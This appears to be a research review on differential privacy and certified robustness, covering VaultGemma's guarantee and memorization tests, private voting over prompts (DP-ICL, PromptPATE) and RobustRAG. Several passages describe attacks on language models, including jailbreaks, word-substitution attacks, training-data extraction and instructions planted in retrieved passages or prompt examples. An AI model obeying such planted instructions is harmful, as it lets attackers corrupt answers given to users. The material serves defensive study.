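But a third version did significantly worse. It added the full privacy noise to the gradients, without counting the noise in the images toward the privacy guarantee. This version is a better guide to how much a standard guarantee reduces performance, because the argument for counting the image noise has a gap. The result still applies only to a small denoiser in front of a public classifier, and the reduction for DP-CERT could be larger or smaller.

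Pretraining on noisy public data might reduce the need for noisy copies of the private data. *Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing* (2023) pretrained networks on a mixture of clean images and images with varying amounts of noise. The networks still had strong certified robustness after fine-tuning on clean images from a new task, even for a single pass through the data. Those experiments did not involve privacy. If the robustness also survives gradient clipping and noise, an engineer could fine-tune such a network with plain DP-SGD, without adding noisy copies of the private data.

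### Joint certificates from 2026

The backdoor certificate in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* also covers attacks that alter only the inputs, as the special case with no poisoned training data. But with DP-SGD it certifies a vote among many models, while DP-CERT certifies the predictions of a single model and incurs the privacy loss only once.

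Any valid smoothing certificate implies Jin and colleagues' Robust Privacy. DP-CERT's certified predictions would therefore hide small details of the input, in addition to the protection the model's differential privacy guarantee (ε) gives training records.

### How PATE could provide certificates

None of these systems uses PATE, although PATE avoids the problem of making noisy copies of private examples. Its student learns from public inputs, so an engineer can make any number of noisy copies of each input and give them the label that the teachers released for the original. This does not add to ε, because reusing a released label is post-processing, and the student does not need gradient clipping or gradient noise. Randomized smoothing can then certify the student's predictions.

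Experiments would be needed to find out how large the certificates would be. The MNIST student trained with Confident-GNMax had only 286 labels, and noisy copies of the labeled images would reuse those labels. If the teachers' vote gave an input the wrong label, every copy would have the same wrong label. The student might then misclassify similar images, with a large certified radius around each wrong prediction.

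Smoothing the teachers' vote directly would use far more of the privacy budget, because every noisy copy of an input would be a new query. With vote noise of standard deviation 40, 10,000 copies of one image could raise ε to about 23 at δ = 10⁻⁵ if the privacy analysis ignores agreement among the teachers. Accounting for strong agreement would lower the total, but the ensemble would still have to answer thousands of queries to certify one prediction.

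To use less of the privacy budget ε, each teacher could smooth its own prediction and then cast one vote. A private record would still affect only one vote, so the image would use no more of ε than an ordinary query. If 180 of 250 teachers had certificates of radius r for the winning class, at least 180 would still vote for it after any change smaller than r. However, that count depends on the private data, so publishing it as part of a certificate would require adding noise and using more of ε. If each teacher classified 10,000 noisy copies of the image, a single image would also take 2.5 million network runs.

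## Language models trained or prompted with differential privacy

Engineers can also use DP-SGD to train language models. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters trained from scratch this way. The guarantee covers the text the model learned from, but not its answers to hostile prompts. The same limit applies to differentially private methods that leave the model unchanged and put private examples in its prompt.

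### What VaultGemma's guarantee protects

The *VaultGemma* technical report (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. A record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words. The engineers split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so a record may be one page of a report or a handful of unrelated web pages.

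Very large batches made this guarantee practical. The dataset had 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences, and each batch held about 518,000 sequences. Each sequence therefore appeared in only about one batch in 25,000, so a noise multiplier of just 0.61 was enough for 100,000 steps. Large batches also keep the noise from obscuring the gradient. With a billion parameters, the noise vector has a length of about 19,000C, while the clipped gradients in one batch can add up to 518,000C.

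Wang and colleagues' 2026 correction should not affect this ε. Google's accounting defines neighbouring datasets by blanking out a sequence instead of removing it, so both datasets have the same size and expected batch size.

Repeated text gets much weaker protection. A document could enter the training mixture up to seven times, and Google counts each copy as a separate record. For a passage that appears in seven sequences, group privacy gives an ε of 14, which lets the probability of an outcome change by a factor of up to 1.2 million.

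Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in the *VaultGemma* announcement that if a fact appears in only one training sequence, the model's response to any query will be statistically similar to that of a model that never trained on that sequence. But if many sequences contain the fact, the model can generally provide it.

### Two memorization tests with different results

Google tested VaultGemma for memorization on about a million samples of training text. It gave the model 50 tokens from each sample and checked whether the model produced the next 50, counting both exact copies and near copies, which differed by up to 10%. VaultGemma produced neither, but all earlier Gemma models, which were trained without differential privacy, had produced some.

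In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran a similar test in 2026 on text that a model was more likely to memorize. They used 14,460 sequences that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text.

| Model | Exact copies, one try | Exact copies, best of five tries |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 9.8% |
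| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The two results are compatible because Google sampled its test text uniformly, and most of it probably appeared once. For a sequence that appears five times, ε rises to 10, and the guarantee rules out very little. Diwan and colleagues could not check whether Google's training data contained these sequences, but in one case VaultGemma completed the second half of a cryptographic hash, which nobody could guess. The 30% reduction compared with Gemma 2 2B may not come from privacy alone, because that model has twice as many parameters and larger models memorize more.

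The researchers also asked for the contact details of people with common first names. Two of 200 answers matched real people, but the researchers caution that this is not calibrated evidence of memorization.

### What the guarantee cost in accuracy

VaultGemma is much less accurate than a recent Gemma model of the same size. Google compares VaultGemma with GPT-2, a model from 2019. The table gives scores in percent.

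| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

On the harder version of ARC, VaultGemma scored 26.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Sinha and McKenna conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier. The comparison with Gemma 3 probably makes the performance loss from private training look larger than it is, because VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 design and data.

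The loss also shows in longer answers. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured what share of the factual statements in each response were correct. On science topics, the average was 39.5% for VaultGemma, 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2. On topics in artificial intelligence, VaultGemma averaged 43.2% and GPT-2 averaged 27.7%.

### Private fine-tuning in 2026

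That study, from September 2026, still used VaultGemma as its privately pretrained model. Other work applies differential privacy only to fine-tuning. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) fine-tunes a large code-completion model on private code. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) chooses a mixture of public pretraining sources to suit the private data, then privately fine-tunes the last layers of GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters). On mathematical web text at ε = 1, the chosen mixture lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 13% compared with an equal mixture.

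The protected unit differs even within that paper. The guarantee covers everything one user wrote in a collection of company emails, but only a single example in the mathematical text. In both cases, ε does not apply to the pretraining data. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, because it may have memorized personal details before private fine-tuning began.

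### Why a hostile prompt is an altered input

A language model receives a prompt after training, when its parameters are fixed. An attacker who changes the prompt is therefore attacking the model's input, like one who changes the pixels of an image. A common kind of attack is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its safety training should have made it refuse.

The earlier argument about altered images also applies to prompts. The guarantee limits how much one training sequence can change the chance that a given prompt defeats the model, but that chance can still be high. Sinha and McKenna's statement about "any query" covers hostile queries, but it means only that the answer will resemble another model's, and the same prompt may defeat that model too.

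Google does not claim that differential privacy protects VaultGemma from adversarial inputs. The model card, Google's *vaultgemma 1b*, lists seven benchmarks and the memorization test, but no test with adversarial prompts. In it, Google encourages developers to add their own content safeguards. VaultGemma is only pretrained, so it has no safety training for a jailbreak to overcome.

Some attacks on text resemble adversarial images because they make small changes to an existing input. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) changed a few words in each text so that BERT, a widely used language model at the time, misclassified it, while people still understood it correctly. Other attacks add misspellings or unusual characters. In a jailbreak, however, the attacker can write the whole prompt instead of altering a harmless one, so no perturbation size r describes what the attacker may do.

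### Why pixel certificates do not carry over to text

Randomized smoothing for images adds a little noise to every pixel value. Tokens can't be adjusted this way because they are entries in a vocabulary (VaultGemma's has 256,000), and entries with neighbouring numbers may have nothing in common. An engineer could instead add noise to the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. But an attacker replaces whole tokens, and the certified region around one token's list may contain no other token's list.

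The distance between two texts is also a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. Adding the single word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can keep the meaning even if it replaces every word. A certificate for text therefore has to specify which edits it covers, such as a limited number of word replacements. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have built smoothing certificates for bounded changes to text mostly for conventional models, such as sentence classifiers, and that certificates for large generative models have been studied comparatively little.

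Tracking the range of values in each layer is an alternative to smoothing. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark of attacks on text, points out that this approach requires strong assumptions about a network's design and is hard to adapt to transformers, the networks behind modern language models.

### Private voting over prompts

A language model can learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. This is in-context learning. If the examples are private, a user may be able to extract them with a suitable query. One defence applies the idea behind PATE to prompts. Wu, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, call their version DP-ICL. For each query, it works as follows:

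1. Draw a random sample of the private examples and split it into disjoint groups.
2. Build one prompt from each group by adding the user's query to the examples.
3. Run the language model on every prompt and count the answers.
4. Add bell-curve noise to the counts and return the answer with the highest total.

As in PATE, one private example can change only one vote, and each answer uses some of the privacy budget. The researchers therefore fixed the number of queries at 10,000 and set the noise so that all the answers together stayed within the chosen ε. They used ten prompts per query, each with four examples drawn from 8,000 private ones.

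The table gives accuracy in percent with GPT-3 Babbage, a small language model from OpenAI. The fifth column gives the accuracy of a vote of ten prompts without noise.

| Task | No examples | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | Vote without noise | One ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 86.6 | 92.0 | 92.8 | 92.9 | 91.9 |
| Product reviews (Amazon) | 93.8 | 93.8 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 93.6 |
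| News topics (AG News) | 52.6 | 75.5 | 81.0 | 82.2 | 68.8 |
| Question types (TREC) | 23.0 | 24.5 | 26.4 | 26.3 | 27.0 |

On news topics, the private vote was more accurate than a single ordinary prompt, whose accuracy varied widely with the choice of examples. Voting evens out this variation. The Amazon and TREC results show little about how much privacy reduces accuracy, because examples barely improved accuracy on those tasks even without noise.

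Longer answers are harder to vote on because two prompts rarely produce the same one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Voting on every token separately would use up the privacy budget quickly. Wu, Panda and colleagues instead count the words that appear in the answers, privately select the most common ones, and ask the model to write a new answer from them. At ε = 1, conversation summaries written this way scored 40.0 on a measure of word overlap with a human summary. The model scored 35.3 without examples and 43.3 with examples but without privacy protection.

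Two related methods create a set of prompt examples that can serve any number of queries without increasing ε further, because post-processing preserves differential privacy. PromptPATE, from *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots* (Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023), uses the private vote to label a few public texts, which become the examples in a "student" prompt. *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning with Differentially Private Few-Shot Generation* (Tang, Shin and colleagues, 2023) generates artificial examples with a privacy guarantee.

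### The query reaches every voter

Private voting protects the examples from hostile queries. *Auditing Private Prediction* defines the guarantee to cover every possible sequence of queries, including ones an attacker designs. If a query makes the model repeat the examples in each prompt, the ten answers will differ, and text that appears in only one of them is unlikely to win the vote.

That paper's audit of PromptPATE found that leakage depended on the attacker's choices. Each teacher's prompt contained one private example, so the auditors could reliably flip one vote by planting an example, then repeat the same query to measure the effect. The measured leakage came close to the calculated limit. With ordinary queries the leakage was lower but still significant, because a planted example could contain an instruction that changed one teacher's answers to all queries.

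Differential privacy does not protect the accuracy of the answer. Step 2 puts the user's query into every prompt, so an adversarial query can influence all ten votes, just as an altered image reaches all of PATE's teachers. If a manipulated review makes the model answer "positive" to every prompt when the right answer is "negative", the final answer is wrong even though the examples are still well protected.

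### Splitting the untrusted text instead

Voting can protect the answer if the system splits the text that an attacker may have altered. This is possible in retrieval-augmented generation, where a search program finds passages relevant to a question and a language model answers from them. An attacker who controls one web page can plant false statements or instructions in it. If the model reads all the passages together, one bad passage can determine the answer.

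Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer separately from each passage and then combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, the combination is a simple vote. Suppose the system retrieves k passages and the attacker can insert up to k′ of their own, which push out the lowest-ranked ones. The answer is certain to stay the same if, among the k − k′ passages that remain,

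votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > k′

If an attacker inserts one of the ten passages, nine honest votes remain. A 6–3 split among them is safe because the attacker can only make it 6–4, but a 5–4 split can become a tie. Like the certificate for Deep Partition Aggregation, this one needs no noise and holds whatever the attacker writes.

For free-form answers, RobustRAG counts the keywords in the separate answers and has the model write a final answer from the common ones. With ten answers, a keyword must by default occur in at least two to be kept. If only one passage is corrupted, a word that occurs in at least two answers from the uncorrupted passages is always kept, and a word that occurs in none of them is always excluded, so the attacker controls only the words that occur in exactly one. To certify a question, the researchers generate the final answer for every combination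 of those uncertain words and check that every answer is correct.

In tests with the model Mistral-7B and ten passages, one of them corrupted, 71% of answers to multiple-choice questions about current events were provably correct. Accuracy without an attack was 81%. For short written answers to similar questions, 38% were provably correct with the keyword method, and accuracy without an attack was 71%. Each test used only 100 questions, so the 71% provably correct in the multiple-choice test has a margin of error of about nine points.

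Actual attacks did less damage than the certificates allow. When Xiang and colleagues planted an instruction in one passage, the undefended system's accuracy on short answers fell to 5%, while RobustRAG's was 72%. The certificates weaken as more passages are corrupted and disappear when half are. The separate runs made the system 1.2 to 3.7 times slower.

| | DP-ICL | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| What the system splits | Private examples | Retrieved passages |
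| What every voter receives | The user's query | The user's query |
| Noise in the vote | Yes | No |
| What the guarantee covers | Privacy of each example | The answer, against up to k′ bad passages |

RobustRAG's certificate does not cover a hostile query either, because the query again reaches every voter. It also requires useful, uncorrupted passages to outnumber corrupted ones, which may not be the case when an attacker has published several pages on an obscure subject.

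Later papers test their defences against similarly small attacks. *PRA-RAG* (2026) draws several groups of three passages, combines their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the text) and has a language model answer from the combined result. Its default setting poisons one of eight retrieved passages (20% of eight, rounded down).

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have tested whether differentially private training makes a language model easier or harder to defeat with hostile prompts. Google's tests and those of Diwan and colleagues measured how much training text the model repeats. *Auditing Private Prediction* used hostile queries, but only to measure how much information leaked about the examples.

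Two other studies sound relevant but address different questions. *Differentially Private Adversarial Robustness Through Randomized Perturbations* (2020) used a relaxed form of differential privacy to replace words at random, then tested a text classifier on the results. The noise altered the inputs and did not protect the training data. *aiXamine* (2026) ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on many language models and found that privacy scores were almost unrelated to the other scores. Those scores measure how models behave, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of private training.

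If VaultGemma and one ordinary model responded differently to the same jailbreaks, the difference could easily come from chance, so this test would not settle the question. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tried 91 attack templates on 150 models that differed in their data or only in their random training seeds. The best template against one model was also the best against another in only 27% of pairs when the models were pretrained separately on the same data, and in 67% when only the seed of the safety training differed.

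Training settings may matter as much for language models as they did for image classifiers. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that language models fine-tuned with the same ε and δ but different training settings can differ greatly in how much they memorize. Nobody seems to have checked whether the models' resistance to hostile prompts also varies.

A practical test could give copies of one pretrained model the same safety training, some with DP-SGD and some without, using several seeds and settings for each. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes private training at this stage as underexplored. The testers would also have to measure refusals separately from ability, since a weaker model may fail to carry out a harmful request because it cannot do the task.
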